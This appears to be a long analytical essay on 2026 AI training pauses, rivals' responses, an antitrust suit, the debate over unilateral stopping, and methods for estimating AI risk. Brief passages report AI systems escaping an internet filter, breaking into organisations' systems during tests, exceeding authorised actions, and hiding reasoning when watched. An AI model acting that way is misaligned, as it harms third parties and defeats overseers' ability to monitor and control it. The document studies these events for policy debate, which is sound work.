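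The second pause followed another failure of containment. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI still launched another model, GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity work less than six weeks later.

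Amodei described Anthropic's delay in November as raising its standards, not reacting to an incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work towards safety. Smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress by January.

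### Did anyone slow down or speed up?

The most suggestive sequence came in August, when OpenAI announced its pause on the 18th and Anthropic announced a pause in some of its own training on the 31st. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, but it also had its own reasons to pause, having disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Similar accidents at both companies would produce the same sequence even if neither was responding to the other.

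The release dates also don't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Grok 4.6 came out six days before OpenAI announced its training pause, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI's second pause became public. Developers usually spend months preparing a major model, so rivals have little time to change anything except a launch date during a two-week pause, which they may not learn about until it is partly over.

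These few episodes could reveal little about how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose a developer has four main rivals, and each releases a major model every ten weeks on average, at random times. During a two-week pause, there is a 55% chance that at least one rival releases a model, even if they all ignore the pause. If the pause made them release models 50% more often, the chance would rise only to 70%. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 35 such pauses to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if we counted every release rather than just whether there was one.

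When one developer holds back, a rival's release dates matter less than some of its other decisions. The rival might start a larger training run, buy the chips that the first developer no longer needs, or shorten its safety tests. It might also use the extra time to test more thoroughly. Outsiders would learn about most of these decisions months later, if at all.

A longer pause, announced in advance with a fixed start date, would be more informative. Rivals could state their plans beforehand, and independent evaluators could check whether those plans changed. Anthropic's delay until January comes closer than the earlier pauses did, because other companies learned about it weeks before it ended. But Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun, and nobody had recorded the rivals' original plans.

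### Reactions to impressive launches

Companies' reactions to new products are easier to see than their reactions to restraint. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had already built similar technology but had been reluctant to release it, partly because of the risk to its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to speed up its product reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. This is the clearest of the well-known cases because the reports describe a change in the company's caution as well as its speed.

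In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best released model on several tests of reasoning. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded on social media that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. Altman's statement is therefore better evidence of a reaction than the launch date is.

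Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red", postponing work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but was not the reason it came out that week.

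The three cases are famous because rivals reacted, so we can't use them to estimate how often a launch has no effect. They also mostly concern finished products. A developer that releases a model two weeks early may not have invented anything sooner, although it does have less time for testing. Still, each case has direct evidence of a reaction, such as an internal order or a public statement, and nothing comparable exists for the pauses of 2026.

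If launches make rivals hurry, a company can slow them by not launching, even if none of them copies its restraint. Suppose each leading model's launch causes the next rival to release a comparable model seven weeks later instead of nine. Without the first launch, the world would wait nine weeks for a model at that level. The effect could be much smaller if the company has several rivals, since its launches would be only one of their reasons to hurry.

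### Matched promises and the antitrust suit

Rivals have been quicker to match a promise than a delay. After Anthropic committed on 12 September to admitting independent evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such access requires a company to give up only some secrecy and staff time. When Anthropic announced a delay in November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They did not announce a matching delay, but OpenAI had already paused some training in September.

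METR's study of Anthropic shows the kind of scrutiny that evaluators could provide, but one study, with much of its evidence redacted, does not amount to continuing access. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face appeared in August, before the pledge, so it can't count toward fulfilling it. To judge whether either company has kept its promise, outsiders would need to know how many evaluators it has admitted, which systems they can inspect, and what they may publish. In his November essay, Amodei proposed making such evaluators a legal requirement.

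Coordinated restraint also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs rely mainly on the rival companies' public endorsements of Amodei's September essay, and also cite the employees' July open letter.

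The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally requires evidence of an agreement, since competitors may lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself. Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but offering to slow down if competitors do the same is legally riskier.

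Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow exemption covering conversations about safety. Altman welcomed federal safety rules, but wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Both could be right, because companies can admit evaluators on their own but would need an agreement to jointly limit the pace of development.

Smaller developers have a commercial reason to oppose such a limit. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that an industry-wide freeze would give the market to whoever has the strongest model when it begins. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller firms might have to sell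 to a larger one or close. These objections are strongest against a freeze that keeps every developer in its current position. A limit on only the most capable systems would let smaller companies catch up, but it could also bring more developers to the dangerous level at the same time.

The lawsuit may also make it harder to learn how companies respond to one another. If a company slows down because a rival did, its lawyers will probably advise it to give another reason.

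## If others will carry on, is there still reason to stop?

A company that expects its rivals to carry on can treat that as a reason to carry on too, and each rival can do the same. In the autumn of 2026, people who all thought AI might kill everyone argued in public about whether this is a good reason. They disagreed partly about morality, but much of the dispute depended on three questions of fact: how likely others are to follow a company that stops, how much a careful company can do with a lead, and how hard alignment is.

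### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) sorted the possible strategies into two types, adapting a scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. People would use the time to research alignment, find ways to increase human intelligence, or make the pause harder to break.

Plan C is for a world that fails to get a global pause. The most safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next developer lasted. They would spend that time on alignment research, using systems on the brink of superintelligence. Just before the others caught up, they would release a system they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls this "burning the lead" and admits it is dangerous.

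SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Alexander defines it, safety-minded companies have a duty to stop, their employees to quit, and safety-minded countries to ban or heavily restrict AI development, whatever anyone else does. The duty to quit applies even to alignment researchers at a company they consider better than its rivals. Plan A is Alexander's first choice, but he objects that SURA's supporters would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in Plan A's chances.

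People raised his worry before it had a name. One contributor to *ai pause will likely backfire*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a company or country that halts alone is not credible without assurances, and that halting alone would favour the least responsible developers. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by Alexander, a supporter proposes a monitored agreement between the United States and China. The opponent replies every time as if the supporter wanted America to pause alone, which the supporter doesn't think would work either.

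These arguments hold only if others are unlikely to follow. Public statements by company heads don't settle how likely that is. In *Special Report*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira replayed a January 2026 interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused, Hassabis said "I think so", but added that coordination is hard. Shapira complained that a policy lead at Google DeepMind later mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which left outsiders unsure whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

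In March, the campaign StopTheRace.ai planned a protest asking companies to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. Alexander, in *Open Thread 424* (2026), thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to lead to a pause. He noted that Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment.

A company's promise to stop once everybody else has agreed is weak evidence that it would follow a rival that stopped first. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) pointed out that each week a company holds back gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

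### Pauses that can end

Three days after Alexander's post, Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause, and had conceded this deep in the post. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is easier than first negotiating a definition with everyone else. It then invites other companies and governments to improve the definition, and resumes training if nobody follows.

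StopTheRace.ai wanted a different kind of conditional pause, one that would begin only after everyone had agreed. A company risks nothing by promising to join such a pause, but its promise may never take effect. Irving's company, by contrast, makes a sacrifice at the start that its rivals can see.

The condition also changes what rivals gain by ignoring the pause. If a company leaves for good, the others have one fewer competitor whether or not they slow down. If it will return in three months unless they pause too, they can keep it from competing only by doing so. But they may still prefer to use the three months to get ahead.

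The following figures are invented, but they show how the disputed facts affect the decision. Suppose stopping alone would raise the total risk. Then stopping is worthwhile if the chance that it leads the others to stop is greater than

(risk if it stops and nobody follows − risk if it stays) ÷ (risk if it stops and nobody follows − risk if others follow)

| Situation | Kind of stop | Risk if it stays | Risk if others follow | Risk if nobody follows | Chance of others following needed |
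|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead has modest value | Permanent | 20% | 5% | 23% | 17% |
| | Ends if nobody follows | 20% | 5% | 20.5% | 3% |
| A careful leader can do a lot | Permanent | 10% | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| | Ends if nobody follows | 10% | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| Alignment is very hard | Permanent | 60% | 5% | 62% | 4% |
| | Ends if nobody follows | 60% | 5% | 60.5% | 1% |

If a careful leader can greatly reduce the risk, a company should stop only if it is fairly confident that others will follow. If alignment is so hard that even a careful leader would probably fail, the company loses little by stopping, so a small chance of a joint pause is enough to justify it. People with the same moral views can therefore disagree about SURA because they disagree about how much a careful leader can reduce the risk.

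The conditional pause needs a lower chance of success in every case because the company can resume development with part of its lead intact. But it may be less persuasive. In the top case, suppose a permanent stop has a 25% chance of persuading the others to stop and a temporary one has only 5%. The expected risk is then 18.5% with the permanent stop and 19.7% with the temporary one.

Irving also disputes that a conditional pause is simply easier to ask of a company. The company has to decide whether others have followed, and the evidence will be ambiguous. For example, a rival might cancel its largest training run but continue hundreds of small experiments. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on this sort of evidence. A company that wants to resume can also interpret any ambiguity in its own favour, unless it has let someone else make the judgment.

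### What a careful company can do with a lead

On 29 September, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, wrote, "You can't do safety from second place." The remark came up in an interview by Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* It is too strong as a general claim, since universities and government institutes do useful safety research without leading models. But Plan C does need a leading developer, because its alignment research would use systems more advanced than anyone else has.

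Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that he thought a very well executed version of Plan C had a better than 90% chance of working. His overall estimate of the chance of doom is 25%, so he expects real companies to do considerably worse. Habryka found it hard to believe that anyone could solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Recent leads between individual models have been closer to seven weeks, though a joint lead could be longer because it is measured against the first developer outside the group.

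Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure than either of them. He thinks the plan could fail because the method doesn't work, because companies carry it out badly, or because people misuse properly aligned systems. He agrees with Alexander that this uncertainty is a reason to prepare for both plans, and considers it Alexander's best point. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help Plan A, and probably Plan C too. If so, campaigners would not have to give up one plan to pursue the other.

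Plan C also requires companies to keep a nearly superintelligent system secure while they study it. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release, there is a good chance the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. Even a 10% chance of theft each month would compound to 47% over six months. Christiano would pause progress on the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment are ready, whereas under Plan C companies would continue until the last safe moment.

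That moment may be hard to recognise. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Companies following Plan C would have to make the same kind of judgment about a more capable system, with rivals closer behind and much more money at stake.

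People who favour staying also expect a careful leader to influence the law, but that influence need not always favour restraint. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would make dangerous development harder to halt. Under the leaked draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to take a detailed case to a single federal court, and any order to stop would expire after 45 days. The draft is only one part of the company's record.

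### Is a careful racer still a racer?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing to win, though he claims only medium confidence. He summarises the reasoning behind both: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

Buterin's argument draws on Alexander's own earlier writing, which called violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for people who are right or wrong, and logical debate an asymmetric one because in good conditions it favours whoever has the better case. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because any developer that considers itself the most responsible could use the same reasoning to go faster.

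The objection holds only if several developers see themselves this way and speed up when others do. Both conditions are plausible, and there is direct evidence that companies have hurried in response to rivals' launches. Unlike an ordinary race, though, Plan C ends with a joint pause before anyone releases a superintelligence. Until then, a company preparing to use up its lead behaves much like one that only wants to win, so outsiders have to trust that it will stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

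Alexander replied that he does favour bargains that benefit everyone, and had said so repeatedly, but that he rejects unilateral surrender by the better side once bargaining has failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his examples. Alexander votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it.

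Ben Pace offers analogies that he thinks fit better. In one, Mexican drug cartels are raising an army to overthrow the government. Some citizens raise their own army to overthrow it first, and promise to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it has already defeated the cartels, should reward the citizens' army or arrest its members too. In another, a social media platform is so addictive that it kills its users. A group builds an equally deadly competitor and plans to make it safe once everybody has joined.

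These analogies differ mainly in where the danger comes from. In an election or a war, one side will win, and withdrawing makes it more likely that the worse side does. Pace's second army and second platform each add a new danger. AI is like the election or war if only the first superintelligence matters, and like Pace's examples if every powerful system could cause a catastrophe. The army example also leaves out the hardest part of the question, which is that others will carry on. The cartels have already lost, so the second army is easier to condemn.

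Pace's last example is closer to the real choice. A company working on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the company's staff are more upstanding and slightly better at safety. Whether an employee should stay depends partly on how much protection that slight advantage in safety provides. It may also depend on whether people should build such devices at all.

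### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this argument long before anyone applied it to AI companies. Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers a scientist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons who knows that an equally able person will take it if he refuses. Glover distinguishes the claim that somebody else would do the same thing from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

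Glover used a story to attack the claim that an imperceptible harm doesn't count. A hundred armed bandits each steal lunch from one of a hundred villagers, and each lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, a person is responsible for a fraction of it even if nobody can perceive that fraction.

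Glover took the scientist's argument more seriously. If the outcome would be the same, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes has to accept the argument. But he insisted on counting side effects, including how one refusal may influence other people. A researcher who leaves an AI company quietly and one who leaves with a public warning may both be replaced by equally good people, but the warning can still change the outcome.

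Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described several "mistakes in moral mathematics". One is to credit people with their share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people can together save a hundred trapped miners, and you could be one of the four. If you instead went elsewhere, you could save ten other people by yourself, and a fifth rescuer would take your place with the miners. Your share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, but going elsewhere would raise the total saved from 100 to 110.

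An alignment researcher who expects an equally good replacement should reason the same way, because her leaving would reduce the company's safety work by less than her share of it. An engineer who trains new models should not count his full share of the danger either, if the company would replace him within a week. But neither should count the benefit in full while reducing only the harm, though anyone would be tempted to.

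Parfit thought it was also a mistake to consider only the effects of each act alone. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot changed whether he died. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. Five interchangeable developers would be in this position, and none could escape blame by pointing to the other four.

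However, blaming the group doesn't necessarily settle what one member should do. Frank Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987) gives the example of fast traffic. All the drivers on a road may be going too fast, but one who suddenly slows down could cause a pile-up. Each driver should want everyone to slow down, but should perhaps keep up with the others until they do. Whether an AI company is in that position again depends on what happens if it slows down alone.

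### Small chances of large harms

Some harms occur only when many people's contributions pass a threshold. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers who buy a chicken don't trigger a new order, but a customer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after each sale.

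In general, if an act has a one-in-N chance of triggering a harm N times as large as a single share, its expected harm is

(1/N) × (N × h) = h

where h is the size of one share. A low probability of making any difference is therefore no excuse by itself. Parfit had made a similar point about a nuclear engineer: a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is worth thinking about even if the same chance of killing one person isn't. For a population of eight billion, raising the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point means 800,000 more expected deaths.

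AI fits Kagan's pattern best where there are many small contributors. Alexander compared working on advanced AI with paying to use it, a comparison that Mowshowitz rejects. If a company rents another server for every 1,000 subscribers, one subscription has a 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering a new server, so paying subscribers do contribute. But if the company has 2,000 researchers and 50 million subscribers, and we crudely assume that the two groups contribute equally in total, each researcher contributes as much as 25,000 subscribers.

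The same calculation applies to protest. Wiblin argues that pressure on AI companies has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because the companies fear that talented staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. Suppose a company would cancel a dangerous launch if 50 employees objected, and the number of other objectors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. One more employee then has a 1% chance of being the fiftieth. Someone who resigns in protest may have more influence over this launch, but won't be there to object to the next one.

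The one-in-N rule is unreliable with so few leading developers. Suppose a pause would work only if at least four of five companies stopped, and would then cut the risk by ten percentage points. Under the rule, each company's share would be two points. But one company's decision matters only if exactly three of the other four stop. If each of the others independently has a 10% chance of stopping, the probability of this is 0.4%, and the company's expected contribution is 0.04 points. If each has a 75% chance, the probability is 42%, and the contribution is 4.2 points.

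These companies can also learn about each other's plans by talking, within the limits of competition law, or by watching what the others do. Kagan's customer has an average expected effect because he knows nothing about the butcher's sales. Mark Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), argued that real supply chains often have so much slack that one purchase has far less than the average effect. Similarly, a company may know that two of its rivals will never stop, and then its own decision cannot complete a pause of four.

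Much AI research has no threshold of this kind, because extra work mainly changes when dangerous capability arrives. If reaching that capability takes 1,000 units of research and the field completes ten units a week, removing one unit delays it by a tenth of a week, or about 17 hours. The one-in-N rule also doesn't describe a developer whose own system might escape, since that risk depends on the developer's safeguards.

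Kagan argued that even cases like Glover's beans must contain a hidden trigger, because if thousands of imperceptible changes take someone from comfort to agony, some single change must make a difference. Julia Nefsky disagreed in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). She argued that where the boundary between two conditions is vague, there may be no single step at which things become worse, and so no trigger whose probability we could estimate.

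Her reply has little force in the case of a sudden takeover, which either happens or doesn't, but it applies better to a gradual loss of human control. If thousands of organisations each hand a few more decisions to AI, people could end up powerless although no single decision took their power away. If we judged each organisation's choice only by whether it was decisive, we might count them all as harmless.

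In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggested another reason to act. A person can help to bring about a result even if their action doesn't determine whether it happens, as long as the outcome isn't already settled. On this view, a company has some reason to support a joint pause while one remains possible, even if its support will probably not be decisive. It has no such reason if the others are certain to carry on.

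### Wrong whatever others do

Some people would reject all these calculations. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. Mowshowitz doesn't think morality consists of fixed duties, but he thinks building something that might kill everyone clearly violates them. He allows that somebody might have a good enough reason to do it anyway, but he doesn't think the fact that others would otherwise do it is good enough.

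Glover named a principle of this kind after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended a related idea in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs work. If George turns down a job developing them, it will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as another item in the calculation, when they are what makes his actions his own.

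A consequentialist can answer that the people in danger care more about surviving than about who endangers them. If a careful company's participation would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 17.5%, its refusal would add 200 million expected deaths. George's integrity matters to him, but it seems much less important than 200 million lives.

Defenders of the duty can reply that a rule against killing forbids killing even to prevent more killings. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. The duty needs some limit, since driving a car also puts strangers at risk, but a 10% chance of killing everyone would far exceed any reasonable limit. Many philosophers who accept such duties also think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. That exception is hard to apply here, because the company would be risking the same catastrophe it hoped to prevent.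 It would need strong evidence that its participation made everyone safer.

Consequentialists have their own reason to demand such evidence, because companies are poor judges of whether they are more careful than their competitors. Suppose a company believes its participation lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, but companies with this belief are right only 30% of the time and raise the risk by the same amount when they are wrong. Acting on the belief would then raise the expected risk by one point. A rule against building without independent confirmation would do better than letting each company decide, even though it would sometimes keep out a company that was safer.

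Irving's pause would satisfy the stricter duty while it lasted, because the company would stop building more powerful systems but keep its alignment researchers. The two views differ on what to do when the pause is due to end and no other developer has paused. Irving's company would resume training, while someone who believes in the duty would continue the pause and let rivals go ahead.

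## What would justify confidence that development does more harm than good?

Many people on both sides of the debate over stopping AI development agree that a company needs strong evidence before it builds something so dangerous, but how much it needs depends on what the evidence has to show. It takes less evidence to show that AI development is a bad bet than to be confident that it does more harm than good, because someone can reasonably refuse a bet that they think would probably turn out well.

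### A bad bet and a confident verdict

Suppose that success is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 19, and not going ahead is worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 19 = 1 − 20p

so the break-even risk is 5%. Now suppose nobody is sure what the risk is. There is an 80% chance that it is 1%, which would make going ahead worth 0.8, and a 20% chance that it is 20%, which would make going ahead worth −3. The average risk is 4.8%, just under break-even, and the expected value of going ahead is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.04.

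If people could learn the true risk first, they would go ahead only if it was 1%. That plan is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is 0.60 more than going ahead without knowing. Economists call this difference the value of information. (The "true" risk here means the probability a careful person would give after all the research there was time to do.)

| Chance that the risk is 20% rather than 1% | Average risk | Value of going ahead | Better choice without learning more | Extra value of learning first |
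|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95% | 0.61 | Go ahead | 0.15 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.04 | Go ahead | 0.60 |
| 25% | 5.75% | −0.15 | Refuse | 0.60 |
| 50% | 10.5% | −1.10 | Refuse | 0.40 |
| 95% | 19.05% | −2.81 | Refuse | 0.04 |

The better choice switches from development to refusal as the chance that the risk is high rises from 20% to 25%. At both levels, learning whether the risk is high or low is worth 0.60, far more than the difference between the two choices. At 25%, people should refuse even though there is a 75% chance that the risk is low and development is worthwhile. They could be confident that development does more harm than good only in the bottom row, where further research has little value.

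No real test would reveal the risk exactly. Suppose a test flags 90% of systems with a 20% risk and 10% of those with a 1% risk. In the original example, using this test is worth about 0.48 more than going ahead without it. If the test flags only 60% of the dangerous systems and 40% of the others, the gain falls to about 0.10. The gain is zero if nobody would stop after a bad result, or if the only way to run the test is to build the dangerous system and release it.

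### Break-even risks under different moral views

Published estimates of the break-even risk, above which development does more harm than good, range from 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's central case to about 97% in Bostrom's simplest one. Development would do more harm than good on every view considered if the lowest credible estimate of the actual risk were above this range, and more good than harm if the highest were below it. Either result would answer the question without settling the moral argument. At present, the range of credible risk estimates overlaps almost completely with the range of break-even risks.

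The method's result therefore depends on the assumptions. At a risk of 10% and a γ of 2, for example, Jones's figures count against AI if it brings only 10% growth, but in its favour if it also halves mortality.

The average of the different moral views' thresholds has no clear meaning. Suppose you are equally unsure between two views. On one, a catastrophe is as bad as success is good, so the break-even risk is 50%. On the other, it is 99 times as bad, so the break-even risk is 1%. If success is equally valuable on both views, catastrophe is on average 50 times as bad as success is good, and the combined break-even risk is about 2%. If catastrophe is instead equally bad on both views, the combined figure is about 34%. Neither view determines which scale to use. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord devote much of their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to how to compare stakes between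 moral theories, and philosophers still disagree.

### Breaking the risk into steps

Comparing the risk with a threshold requires an estimate of the risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

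| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
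| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The total is also unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he put low and then high figures into every step, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

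The steps are more useful than the total because they show where two people disagree and which evidence would matter. The events of 2026 are relevant mainly to the top two rows. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI that can plan and act, and some of it has already broken into other organisations' computers. Someone who now treats those two steps as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets about 10%. A developer that found a cheap and reliable way to stop AI systems seeking power would lower the third figure, and anyone using the model could calculate how much the total fell.

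Carlsmith warns that the number of steps in an argument can distort the estimate of its probability. People are often reluctant to give any step more than about 80%, so an argument with ten steps will seem to have at most an 11% chance of being right. If each step deserved 95%, the total would be 60%. As a check, he rewrote his six-step argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer steps isn't always safer, since a single broad step can hide several things that all have to happen.

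Dependence between steps causes a subtler mistake. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards a takeover has an 80% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance, which suggests a total of 12.5%. The correct total is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

because once one step has happened, alignment is probably hard and the next step is more likely. People find it difficult to imagine how much an early step would change their minds, so they tend to leave the later figures too low.

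The verdict can be very uncertain even when the total is correct. Suppose the true probability of each of three steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average risk that all three happen is 12.5%, well above a 5% break-even risk, so refusing is better on average. But of the eight equally likely combinations, four give a risk below 1%, three give about 8%, and one gives 73%, so there is an even chance that someone who knew the true probabilities would go ahead.

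Carlsmith's total is also a lower limit for the danger he studied, since AI could take over without every step happening as he describes. It also leaves out deliberate misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse, careless organisations and competition as separate routes, and note that blocking one may leave the others open. But adding up routes can overstate the risk. If an analyst lists twenty routes that each have a 0.1% risk but writes down 1% for each because it feels small, the total comes to about 18% instead of 2%.

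*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tries to account for both dependence and multiple routes by replacing the chain with a map of the main hypotheses in the debate and the links between them. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It covers how advanced AI might arrive, how suddenly it might improve, whether safety research would help, and how people could lose control. A user can enter probabilities and see how changing one affects everything that depends on it.

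A map like this requires many judgments. If a hypothesis depends on five others, each either true or false, a complete model needs 32 probabilities for that hypothesis alone. The project's report offers a structure and some initial software rather than an agreed estimate of the risk. Two people could fill in the map honestly and still get very different totals, but they could then identify which links caused the difference.

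### Combining and scoring experts

Asking experts for the total avoids this arithmetic, but it hides the reasoning, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that experts have no standard method for estimating it. The result also depends on how their estimates are combined. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2%, the mean is 12.6%, and a third common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 2.9%. If the break-even risk is 5%, the mean supports refusing, while the other two support going ahead.

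*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts from many countries answered the same questions in several rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The study did not ask what could be done about each risk or how well those measures would work, and its authors note that the ranking is not a cost-benefit analysis. Agreement that a risk is serious therefore gives only weak support for a conclusion about whether to accept it.

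Analysts can also check how good the experts are. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for nuclear and other engineering risks in which experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do better. Forecasting tournaments similarly score accuracy, commonly by the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

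Scores like these can show who is reliable about the next year or two, but in the 2022 tournament they didn't help to choose between views on long-run risk. Scoring people on the steps of a risk model that resolve soon would be more useful. Such steps include whether a developer will lose track of one of its systems for more than a week, or whether a new alignment method will still work on the next generation of models. Experts who repeatedly predicted these steps correctly would deserve more weight on the later ones, although their skill might not carry over.

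### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The economist Charles Manski criticises governments for planning with "incredible certitude", making exact predictions that the evidence cannot support. His *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) discusses how to plan without it. A planner may be unsure which of several models is right, which economists call ambiguity. She may also suspect that none of them is right, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats separately as misspecification. Both worries are reasonable in the case of AI.

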